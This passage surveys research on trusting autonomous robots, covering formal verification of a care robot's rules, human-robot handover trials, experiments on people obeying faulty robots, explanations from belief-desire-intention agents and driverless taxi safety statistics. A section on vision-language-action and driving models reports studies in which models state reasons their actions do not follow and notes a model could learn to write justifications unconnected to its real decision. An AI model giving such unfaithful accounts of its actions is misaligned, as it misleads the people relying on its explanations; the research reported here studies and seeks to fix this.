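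The requirement fails, and the program returns the counterexample B, B, B, ..., in which the bell rings at every step and the robot answers the door forever. A person must then decide how to respond. One option is to assume that the bell always stops eventually, since no visitor rings forever. The system must then move from B to A, and the requirement holds. Another option is to give the fridge alert higher priority. The requirement then holds without any assumption about visitors, but they have to wait during the announcement.

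Both repairs satisfy the formula, but its "eventually" sets no deadline. A robot that mentioned the fridge after three days would satisfy it too. If the person must instead hear about the fridge within five steps, changing the priorities still works, but assuming that the bell eventually stops does not, since the bell might ring for six.

### What the proofs established

Dixon and colleagues translated the Care-O-bot's real rules into a model with 130,593 reachable states and checked seven requirements against it. Each check took 6 to 13 seconds on an ordinary computer.

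| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the robot has not alerted anyone, it eventually goes to the living room and announces it | False | The doorbell may take precedence |
| The same, once the robot has selected the fridge rule | True | Nothing can interrupt the rule |
| If a person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | False | The trip may never start, or another rule may interrupt it |
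| The same, once the robot has selected the trip | False | Another rule may interrupt it |
| If someone has been watching television and the robot has not joined them for an hour, it eventually comes to the sofa and suggests watching together | False | The same two reasons as for the kitchen |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray goes up and the robot then records that it is up | True | Nothing can interrupt the movement |
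| If the fridge alert becomes due during a trip to the kitchen, the trip stops at the next step (unless the tray is moving) | True | The alert has the higher priority |

The researchers had predicted all seven results from the priorities, so the search confirmed their understanding of the rules and did not uncover a hidden bug. The failures still matter to residents, because a person who gives the robot a direct command cannot count on it to obey. Going to the kitchen on request has a priority of 40, below the medicine reminder at 50 and the fridge alert at 60. Many people would welcome an interruption about their medicine, but someone who has sent the robot away because it is blocking the hall might not. The researchers cannot use a proof to decide which of them the priorities should favour.

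Even the results that came out true guarantee less than they appear to. The fridge rule sends the robot to the living room whether or not anybody is there, and the model contained no person. The robot could therefore meet the second requirement by making its announcement to an empty room while the resident was asleep upstairs, in which case the rules would fail validation despite passing verification.

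Another study of the same robot had a more favourable result. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, checked that the robot would go to the kitchen or the sofa when told, offer to watch television and register at 5 pm that medicine was due. They found no errors. They also repeated the checks with four different models of the resident, because proof that a robot copes with a very predictable person is weak evidence of how it will cope with a real one.

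| Model of the resident | Most states searched | Longest check |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among six options each hour from noon to 9 pm | 576,317 | 18 seconds |
| Repeats exactly what a real resident did over 21 hours | 114,501 | 8 seconds |
| Chooses among 26 activities | 1,300,161 | 111 seconds |
| Chooses among 133 combinations of overlapping activities | 4,587,998 | 872 seconds |

The last three models used the record of one person who lived in the house for about four and a half days while its sensors logged 569 starts and ends of activities. The full log was too large for the model checker, so the exact replay stops after 21 hours. The last model allows for people doing several things at once, such as sitting at the table, eating and taking medicine.

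Researchers simplify so much because of the growth shown in the table. The house's 59 sensors alone would allow 2⁵⁹ combinations, or more than 500 quadrillion, if each could independently be on or off. Dixon and colleagues kept their model small partly by leaving out delays of a minute or less.

One study proved that the robot always reaches the kitchen, and another proved that it might not. The results differ because the models made different assumptions about the house. Dixon and colleagues let any sensor change at any moment. They compare their model with an early version of the one that Webster and colleagues used, in which the doorbell never rang, only one rule could become active at a time, and rules had neither priorities nor interruptions. Both results are mathematically correct, but the guarantee that the robot reaches the kitchen is of little use in a house where visitors ring the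 doorbell.

Webster and colleagues proved only that at 5 pm the robot will come to "believe" that medicine is due, meaning that a variable in its software takes the right value. They did not prove that the robot then delivers the reminder or that the person takes the medicine. In the rules that Dixon and colleagues list, the 5 pm reminder has a lower priority than the fridge alert and the doorbell, either of which can interrupt it.

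Residents could also add their own behaviours through an interface, and a new high-priority rule can invalidate an old proof, just as the doorbell did. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the researchers built support for verifying these behaviours. Since a check takes seconds or minutes, a home robot could in principle run one before accepting a new rule and show the owner what the rule would block.

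### Comparing proof, simulation and trials

A proof covers every case, but only in a simplified world. Trials with a real robot avoid that simplification but cover only a few cases, and simulation lies between the two. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) propose checking the same requirements with all three methods. If the results disagree, they suggest treating this as a sign that something is wrong with a model, a requirement or a tool.

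The researchers tried this on a different robot, BERT 2, a humanoid upper body in Bristol that hands parts to a person assembling a table. The robot picks up an object, holds it out and lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. They required 95 per cent of handovers to succeed for factory use and 60 per cent for laboratory use.

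The success rate was at first almost exactly 100 per cent in the proof, 80 per cent in the simulation (80 of 100 runs) and 88 per cent in the trials (88 of 100 attempts, ten by each of ten volunteers). Anyone relying on the proof alone would have approved the robot for the factory.

Tracing the disagreement revealed mistakes in both models. The proof assumed that the robot never drops anything. It also allowed the sensors to take repeated readings for up to 100 seconds, so an error caused only a brief delay, whereas in the trials a missed signal ended the handover. The simulated robot dropped the object in a fifth of runs because the programmers had used placeholder values for properties such as weight and friction. The real robot dropped it in three of 100 separate grip tests and in two of the 100 trials with people.

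The researchers then corrected the models. In the 98 trials in which the grip held, the pressure sensor missed the person's pull seven times and the location sensor missed the person's hand three times. If these errors are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 91/98 × 95/98, or 90.0 per cent. Multiplying by 0.98 for the grip gives 88.2 per cent. The corrected simulation succeeded in 87.8 per cent of 500 runs. It also exposed another fault when the control program crashed in one run because it could not reach the software that plans the arm's movements. With a factor of 0.998 for that crash, the proof gave 88.0 per cent.

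This agreement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had set the failure rates in both models to match the trials, so the models could hardly have produced a very different total. The trials were also few. If the attempts were independent, 88 successes in 100 would be compatible with a true rate between about 80 and 93 per cent. Even 93 per cent would be too low for the factory, but the three matching figures do not establish the rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. The method was more useful earlier, when the answers differed and the researchers had to find out why.

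The other requirements show more clearly what each method can miss.

| Requirement | Proof | Simulation | Trials with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps hold of the object if the person is not ready | Always true in the model | True in all 53 runs where the situation arose | The situation never arose |
| The robot starts at restricted speed | The model had no speeds | Failed in 63 of 500 runs | Failed in 20 of 98 trials |
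| The hand moves slower than 250 mm per second within 10 cm of the person | The model had no distances | The situation never arose | True in all 90 trials with a result |
| The robot always reaches a decision in time | True in the model | Failed once in 500 runs, because of the crash | True in all 93 trials with a result |

The first row is the most worrying for safety. The volunteers, most of them roboticists, had practised until they succeeded three times in a row and were always ready, so the trials could not show whether the sensors ever report readiness by mistake. The researchers observed no such mistakes and therefore set their rate to zero in the formal model. The proof that the robot never lets go too soon thus depends on an assumption that the trials could not test and that may not hold for an inattentive person at home.

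### People who obeyed a faulty robot

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) turned to the human side of the relationship and used the Robot House to examine whether people cooperate less with a robot that has visibly made mistakes. A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), describes the set-up and people's reasons in more detail.

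Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to have lunch with a "friend", who turned out to be away. The friend's robot received them instead. It worked smoothly for some participants, but for the others it did something other than what they chose and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. The robot then asked everyone to do four odd things: throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password the robot supplied.

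People who had met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but they were about as willing as the others to do what it asked. Most participants in both groups complied, although this meant damaging someone's property or invading their privacy. Their willingness depended more on the type of request than on the robot's competence, and whether the effects could be undone made a significant difference. Patton and Wickens found the same gap between stated trust and behaviour in their review.

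Afterwards, 26 of the 40 gave explanations that the researchers classed as "autopilot", meaning they had simply followed instructions. Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were taking part in an experiment, and more may have thought so, because nobody asked them directly. Some compared the situation to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told people to give others electric shocks, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers.

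These explanations make it hard to call the behaviour over-trust. A guest might reasonably suppose that a friend's robot knows what the friend wants done with old letters, and a volunteer that a university would not let anything terrible happen. Salem and colleagues acknowledge this problem but see no easy solution, since an ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the robot's faults, because it had only 40 participants and most of them complied. It shows that people may obey a robot even when they give it low ratings, but not how often an elderly person would obey a malfunctioning robot that repeated the same medicine reminder.

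Other studies of how robots' errors affect people's opinions of them have had mixed results. In *The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, participants followed an interactive storyboard about a domestic robot, and bigger errors went with bigger losses of trust. That agrees with the lower ratings in the Robot House but doesn't show what people would have done. In an earlier experiment that Salem and colleagues cite, however, a humanoid robot that sometimes made inappropriate gestures seemed more likeable than one that made none. Both findings may be right, since a clumsy wave is a much less serious error than a wrong dose.

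A more recent Robot House experiment used similar tasks but varied what people believed about the robot, not how well it worked. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, asked 33 people to look after an absent friend's cat with help from a humanoid robot called Pepper. The robot asked to see their identification, and 25 showed it. It also asked them to fill the cat's bowl. If they asked about the two bottles provided, it warned against the red liquid and approved a clear one labelled "diluted cleaning solution". Twenty-four people filled the bowl, although that count does not show which bottle they used. Only 15 agreed to dance. People did not always comply, and the prospect of embarrassment seems to have put off more of them than the request for personal information.

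### Who vouches for the proof

Like Winikoff's guarantee for a car, a proof about the Care-O-bot's rules depends on working sensors, and Webster and colleagues assumed that these were always accurate. It also depends on working software for planning the robot's route and recognising objects.

Learned components make this harder because they contain no list of rules for an engineer to translate. Dixon (2020) argues in *Verifying Autonomous Robots* for building robots from separate modules whose workings engineers can inspect, and for choosing a verification method to suit each module. A model checker could then establish that the robot never moves its arm when its camera software reports a person nearby, while repeated tests would estimate how often the software misses someone. The overall claim would therefore be statistical, like companies' claims about driverless taxis.

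Residents cannot check any of this themselves. Israelsen and Ahmed call proofs and similar engineering evidence "hard assurances" and note that they serve mainly for certification and often mean little to users. A resident who relies on a proof is really relying on whoever vouches for it. That person needs to confirm that the model matches the software, that the requirements are the ones residents care about and that the assumptions suit an ordinary home. The first of these is more than a formality, since Dixon and colleagues translated the rules by hand and warn that doing so can introduce errors. (A robot that can explain its actions in plain words would help residents in a different way, by letting them question a single decision.)

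Certification also has gaps. The international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, covers hazards such as a robot's shape, noise and movement. Salem and colleagues point out that it leaves out the danger they studied in their experiment, that people rely on a robot too much or too little. They also observed in 2015 that home robots, unlike cars, did not have to pass regular safety inspections. An inspection at the factory would not catch a sensor that wears out or a rule that the owner adds a year later.

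### When a person is behind the robot

Some home robots rely on a remote human operator for tasks their software can't handle. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot priced at $20,000. The company said its staff could, with the owner's permission, remotely guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. While they do, NEO is not autonomous in the sense used here, because a person is choosing its actions.

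Remote control makes it hard to judge a robot's competence. If a robot empties 95 of 100 dishwashers correctly but an operator steers it through 60 of them, the 95 successes are weak evidence of what it can do alone. A useful test would report separately how often the robot finished without help, how often an operator stepped in and how often it failed to ask for help when it needed it. Researchers faced a similar problem long before such robots were products. Dautenhahn, Syrdal and Campbell (2015) concluded from an earlier European project that the field had to move away from "Wizard-of-Oz" studies, in which a hidden person controls the robot. In a later project, users could teach a robot new routines, and researchers ran long-term evaluations with elderly people and their carers in three European countries.

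The privacy objection is that a stranger can look around the home through the robot's cameras, and the company may keep the recordings to train its software. 1X said that owners could declare parts of the home off limits and have people blurred in the operator's view. These settings protect residents only if they work reliably, and blurring a face does not hide a bank statement or a box of pills on the table. Visitors and children have not agreed to be watched or recorded. Remote operation also changes the handover, because control passes to an employee of the manufacturer rather than the person in the room, who therefore needs a way to stop both the robot and the operator at once.

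Fallahi and colleagues offer some evidence on whether people behave differently when they know about an operator. They told 17 participants that a person was controlling Pepper and showed them the control room, and told the other 16 that the robot was acting by itself. A person controlled it for both groups. Of the 17 who knew about the operator, 12 showed their identification, compared with 13 of the other 16, and none of the differences in behaviour was statistically significant. Participants who were told the robot was autonomous rated it higher for sincerity but not for reliability, capability or ethics, and one significant result among four could easily be chance.

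The groups were too small to rule out a real difference in behaviour. The participants were also visitors to a test house, and the session ended once they had fed the cat and finished the robot's games. An owner would have the operator looking into their own kitchen, perhaps every week, and could reasonably object to that even if they had willingly shown a robot their identity card in a laboratory.

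## A robot that answers "why did you do that?"

Few residents can check a proof about their robot's rules, but anyone can ask why it drove away from the table they told it to clear. A good answer must be true and use terms the person already understands. Such answers are easiest to give for robots whose software stores goals and facts explicitly. Robots that run on neural networks can produce more fluent explanations, but these may have little to do with what caused their actions.

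### Why people look for beliefs and desires

People explain one another's actions by what they want and believe. They explain machines the same way. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people do this even with moving triangles and circles. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) recounts his example of a chess computer. Predicting its next move from the physics of its circuits is hopeless, and even its designers may not be able to predict it from the program. An opponent does better to assume that the computer wants to win and will choose a sensible move. This assumption can work even if the computer has no mind.

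Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke gave 90 university students pictures and descriptions of eight actions, performed by a person for 47 of the students and by a humanoid robot for the other 43. The two groups largely agreed on how intentional the actions were and which explanations were plausible, although they differed somewhat over goals and lasting character traits. A machine does not seem to need a human shape for people to explain its behavior by mental states. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) report in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* that people mentioned mental states as often for self-driving cars as for human drivers, and that they rated explanations more highly the more these seemed to refer to a purpose.

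Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, recommend that robots explain themselves in terms of beliefs and desires. They also found a risk that such explanations could encourage people to overestimate what a robot understands. They showed 155 people a video in which someone moved a ball from under one cup to another while a Pepper robot looked away. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's behaviour by supposing that it knew the person was deceiving it, which is probably more than such robots can work out.

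### How a BDI agent works

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program organised around these everyday ideas, which its inventors adapted from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Its beliefs are the information it has stored, such as whether a door is closed, and they may be wrong. Its desires are the results it should bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Programmers give it a library of plans, each with a trigger, conditions that must hold and a list of steps. A step may itself be a goal that needs a further plan.

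*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks a kitchen robot to load used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer to the cups, so the person expects it to collect them first, but it drives to the dishwasher instead. The request has triggered a plan for putting cups away. The robot believes the dishwasher is closed, and it cannot open the door with its hands full, so it adopts a further plan to open the door first.

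A BDI agent's program already contains everything needed to explain its actions. Like the Care-O-bot's rules, it pairs conditions with actions, but the agent also keeps a record of which goal each action serves.

### Six reasons for fetching a card

Winikoff, who listed explanations among his prerequisites for trust, has developed a way for BDI agents to give them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) represents an agent's plans as a goal-plan tree, with the main goal at the top and smaller goals and actions below it. For some goals the agent must complete every branch, while for others it chooses one. In the paper's example, the agent's goal is to get coffee, and it has three ways to do so.

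| Option | When it is available | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen coffee (free but poor) | A staff card is available | Get a staff card (its own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen, get coffee |
| Office coffee (free and decent) | Ann, a colleague, is in her office | Go to the office, get a coffee pod, get coffee |
| Shop coffee (good but expensive) | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee |

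Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. Someone then asks, "Why did you get your own card?" To answer, the method searches for three kinds of reason.

Desires are the goals above the action in the tree. The method leaves out goals where the agent only chooses between options, because the chosen option is more informative. For example, "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee".

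The answer can include three kinds of belief. The first is a condition that the action, or an earlier action, needed to go ahead. The method omits any such condition that the agent brought about on the way, so an explanation for buying coffee would not mention being at the shop. The second is a condition attached to the action or to the goals above it. The third is a reason why an alternative was impossible.

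Valuings are preferences. If the agent could have taken another option, the answer includes its preference for the one it took. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues developed this part of the method in an earlier paper, *Why Bad Coffee?*

In the coffee example, these rules produce six reasons. The last column shows what happens to each if the person asks a narrower question.

| Reason | Kind | Kept for "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" |
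|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No, because either card would serve this goal |
| I had my own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No, because this was a condition for kitchen coffee with either card |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No, because this concerns the choice of coffee |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No, because this concerns the choice of coffee |

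### Asking "instead of what?"

An answer to "why did you do this instead of that?" is a contrastive explanation. Winikoff's method builds one by finding the lowest point in the tree where the two actions diverge. For example, getting one's own card and getting a colleague's diverge at the goal "get a staff card". The method keeps only the reasons that apply at or below that point. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, because someone who asks about this action presumably found the earlier ones unsurprising. This shortens the answer to "I had my own card, and I prefer it to a colleague's."

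How many reasons the method leaves out depends on the question. If the person asks why the agent got its card instead of going to the shop, the two actions diverge at the top of the tree, so the same rules keep all six reasons. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the method combines the answers for every alternative that could have replaced the action, which again gives six reasons in the coffee example.

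Different kinds of reason also call for different corrections. If the agent wrongly believes Ann is out, someone can tell it that she has come back. If it prefers the wrong coffee, its owner can change the preference. If nobody wants coffee any more, the owner can cancel the goal. A person who knows only that the agent went to the kitchen cannot tell which correction to make.

Winikoff also generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 goals and actions, and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid alternative. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant as the full one grew. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for the trees for a lift controller and a delivery system. These results show that the method can handle complicated agents, but counting reasons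 cannot show whether it keeps the ones people need.

### How people judged the answers

Winikoff then recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. He analysed 104 of 161 responses after excluding people who had failed attention checks or rated their trust inconsistently. The participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive explanations and a third none. Software selected the reasons, and a person put them into English. Everyone also saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side for each situation and stated a preference.

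| What the machine did | Reasons in the full version | Contrastive version | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | 3 | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | It had a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | 4 | It was not at the station | Full |
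| Gave supplies to a rescue worker | 7 | It was with the worker and held the supplies, which it had not yet delivered | No clear preference |
| Flew towards the depot | 7 | It was not at the depot and held no supplies | No clear preference |

People preferred the full version when the short one left out what they probably wanted to know. Winikoff points out that the spatula answer makes sense only to someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake. Anyone else would want to hear that the first side was ready. The drone's short answer similarly leaves out its low battery.

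Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full explanations. On a five-point scale, median trust among people who received contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. Among people who received full explanations, the medians were 3.0 for one machine and 3.17 for the other, though the paper is inconsistent about which median belongs to which machine. Winikoff gives no standardised effect sizes. If his tests were two-sided, his p values of 0.009 and 0.042 correspond to effects of roughly 0.32 and 0.24, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

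The other differences were less consistent. People who received contrastive explanations were more confident that the robot had acted correctly in the first two situations, and felt they understood it better in the second. The two groups rated the quality and level of detail of the explanations similarly. The study included dozens of comparisons, so an isolated difference could easily be due to chance.

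More surprisingly, neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Median trust without explanations was 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone, slightly below the medians for the contrastive group and above those for the full group. In the spatula and charging-station situations, people who received no explanation were significantly more confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who received the full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. The wording may also have lowered the drone's ratings, because two of its full explanations mention guiding the rescue worker when its job was to deliver supplies.

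An earlier survey, reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), found evidence that explanations with a single reason were too short and that people particularly liked explanations that included valuings.

The machines in Winikoff's situations always did something sensible, so higher trust was appropriate, but the study could not show whether explanations help people notice a mistake. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot inspected buildings and advised people whether to put on protective gear before going in. One version had a faulty camera and was right only 80 per cent of the time. People who worked with this version made better decisions when it gave better explanations, some of which listed what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor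 had detected. Such a list would help an attentive person discover that the camera was unreliable.

The same data cast doubt on trust ratings as a measure. The researchers had scripted the robot's advice, so when people using the same version performed differently, the difference came from their own decisions. Yet people who decided correctly more often rated the robot as more benevolent, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale for each additional ten percentage points of correct decisions. Winikoff's finding that explanations did not raise trust is therefore weak evidence that explanations are useless, since a good explanation of a bad decision should lower trust.

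### When a robot should speak up

In Winikoff's method, the robot explains itself only when asked. Wang and colleagues studied when a robot should explain itself unprompted. They surveyed 33 students, researchers and teaching staff, who saw a picture of a kitchen robot and read about household tasks in which it did something unexpected. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If someone had a 50 per cent chance of wanting an explanation, one more point of surprise would raise it to 77 per cent. The analysis used 120 answers from the 33 people, and if it treated the answers as independent, the confidence interval is too narrow.

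Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for each unexpected action.

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal only | 1.59 |
| A specific action only | 1.53 |

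The low score for the bare goal seems to conflict with Gyevnar and colleagues' finding that people like explanations that refer to a purpose. A likely reason is that the participants had just read what the task was, so "I am clearing the table" gave them no new information, while "the dishwasher is closed" explained what had puzzled them.

Wang and colleagues' robot detects surprising actions by keeping, for each action, a list of the actions a person would expect next. Before carrying out a plan, the robot checks each step against the list for the step before it. If a step is not on that list, the robot explains it and adds it. A robot that starts with empty lists will explain everything once, so programmers can fill in obvious pairs in advance, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can keep separate lists for different people, because someone who did not hear the order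 to clean the kitchen may be puzzled by the actions that follow.

To explain itself, the robot collects the conditions of the larger plans that led to the current one. It then looks for the next step that will change one of those conditions. In the example, the condition is that the dishwasher is closed, and opening the door will change that, so the robot can explain that it is going to the dishwasher to open it because the door is closed.

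The rule for detecting surprise is easy to add to a BDI agent, but it is crude. The robot adds a step to the list after explaining it once, even if the person was out of the room. The rule also ignores circumstances. If the robot has already explained a trip to the dishwasher and later makes the same trip because a faulty sensor reports the open door as closed, it will stay silent when the person most needs the reason. The rule never triggers when the robot surprises people by doing nothing.

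But the lists could help with a weakness of contrastive explanations. If the robot has recorded that the person expected it to go to the cups, it can guess that "why the dishwasher?" means "why not the cups?" and avoid unhelpful answers like the one about the spatula. Nobody has yet shown that either idea works in a real kitchen. Wang and colleagues ran their program as a simulation and did not test its explanations on people, and their participants never met a robot.

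### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A BDI agent explains an action using the same beliefs, goals and plans that it used to choose the action. If one of those beliefs is false, hearing it can help someone spot the error. The disadvantage is that programmers must write the plans in advance.

Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Some of these models first write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which can look much like a BDI agent's explanation, but the robot's movements may not follow that reasoning. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, show a robot arm that grasped the cream cheese after its model wrote a plan to pick up the soup. On familiar tasks, the written plans were always right, and most failures came from movements that did not carry them out.

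*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes useful reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its action. To pass a strict test of faithfulness, a car must turn right when a researcher overwrites "keep to the lane" in its reasoning with "turn right".

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on a simulated robot arm controlled by a model called DeepThinkVLA. They replaced or removed the model's written reasoning and had the arm repeat the same 100 tasks.

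| Reasoning supplied to the arm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86 |
| Correct reasoning | 89 |
| Its own, with claims about what it was holding reversed | 87 |
| Its own, with the intended action reversed | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| None | 91 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten tasks. The text did influence the arm, since changing it altered roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gripper commands, but the changes in the commands had no clear connection with the text's content.

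In a larger set of tasks, Karnik and colleagues compared the arm's stated intentions to grasp or release something with what its fingers did next. The fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent and hardly moved in the rest. Staying still can be consistent with the stated intention, because the fingers may already be closed or the arm may still be on its way, but moving the opposite way is harder to reconcile with it. When the stated intention was to release something, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

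A driving model called Alpamayo 1.5 did better. In one scene, its written reasoning mentioned a green light for traffic going straight, although the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow and planned to turn left. When Karnik and colleagues substituted reasoning that identified the arrow, the car's planned path slowed towards a stop. They also built a program that detects and corrects faulty reasoning as the model writes it. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the program reduced the number with a collision from 46 to 32. It changed only the text, so the text must have affected the driving. Across all 888 drives, the reduction was small and not statistically significant.

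Even this model's explanations do not reliably match its actions. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 generated an explanation that it would yield to a cyclist, but it steered without slowing down. Its explanation and planned movement were both appropriate in fewer than 5 per cent of the scenes. Its explanations may therefore be least reliable in rare emergencies, when a passenger would most want to know what the car is about to do.

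False reasons matter because people find them convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could not check a language model's answers. Showing them the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a plausible explanation can hide the factors that actually produced the answer, and so lead people to rely on the model too much. Winikoff's participants were less easily persuaded, perhaps because they read lists of obvious facts about pancakes rather than fluent prose.

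### Making words and actions agree

One remedy is to choose movements that match the robot's written plan. Wu and colleagues have the model propose several sequences of movements, simulate the result of each and use a second model to pick the best match. On simulated tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, this improved performance by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods. A robot in a cluttered kitchen would need an equally good simulation of that kitchen. The method also assumes that the plan is right, so if the plan specifies the wrong jar, the robot will be more likely to fetch it.

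Another approach is to reward consistency during training. Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model to check five links, from whether the description of the scene matches the image to whether the planned path fits the stated justification. They used the results as part of the reward for a driving model. In about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61.4 per cent of cases, compared with 43.4 per cent after training for accurate paths alone, but the planned paths were about 4 per cent less accurate. In the scenes with added hazards, the new model responded properly in five of 66 and the comparison models in about three, too small a difference to mean much.

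The consistency scores may also be too high, because the AI model that judged the results had supplied the labels used to train the checker. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not prove that the stated reason caused the action. A model could learn to write a suitable justification for a decision it reached in some other way.

Correcting the text does not help if the robot does not act on it. Karnik and colleagues' program raised the share of correct claims about what the robot arm was holding from 69 to 90 per cent, but the arm's task completion rate stayed at about 78 per cent.

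In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain a robot's actions from its observed behaviour rather than asking the robot for its reasons. They fit a simple, readable model to that behaviour, and a language model puts the relevant part into words. In their user study, people who read these explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately. This is useful to someone who has to live with a machine, even if the explanation does not describe what goes on inside it. But a model fitted to past behaviour may be wrong in situations the robot has not yet met.

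Designers could also combine the two kinds of software as separate modules, as Dixon recommends. A BDI program would choose the goals and plans, and learned components would recognise objects and move the arm. The robot could then truthfully explain why it went to the dishwasher, but not why its hand slipped on the door.

Whatever the robot's design, the reasons it gives need testing. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) proposes a method for checking whether the parts of a question that a language model mentions in its explanation are the ones that most affect its answer. The owner of a household robot can try something similar. If the robot says it went to the dishwasher first because the door was closed, the owner can leave the door open next time and see whether the robot starts with the cups.

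## Driverless taxis: how their safety is measured

The owner of a household robot can leave the dishwasher open and see what the robot does, but a taxi passenger can't safely test how the car reacts to a child running into the road. Passengers and pedestrians therefore depend on other people's measurements. The most obvious measurement is a fleet's crashes per mile, compared with the rate for human drivers. This comparison gives results fairly quickly for dents and minor injuries, but slowly for deaths, which are rare per mile even with human drivers.

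### How many miles a death-free record needs

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−nF) when F is tiny. A record with no fatal crashes is good evidence that the true rate is below F only if a car with rate F would probably have had one over the same distance. The usual standard, 95 per cent confidence, allows such a car a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal crash by luck. Setting e^(−nF) = 0.05 gives nF = 2.996, so n is about 3/F. Conversely, if a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, its operator can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet's rate is below 3/n.

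*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no more dangerous than existing traffic. On American roads, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher.

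The 275 million miles are a minimum. By the same reasoning, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles if there is one death and about 578 million if there are two. Estimating the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate like that of human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, and that about 96 people would die during that driving.

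Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has since driven roughly the distance in their example, but with paying passengers. Its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo still does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, saying it has driven too few miles in its cities for a statistically significant result.

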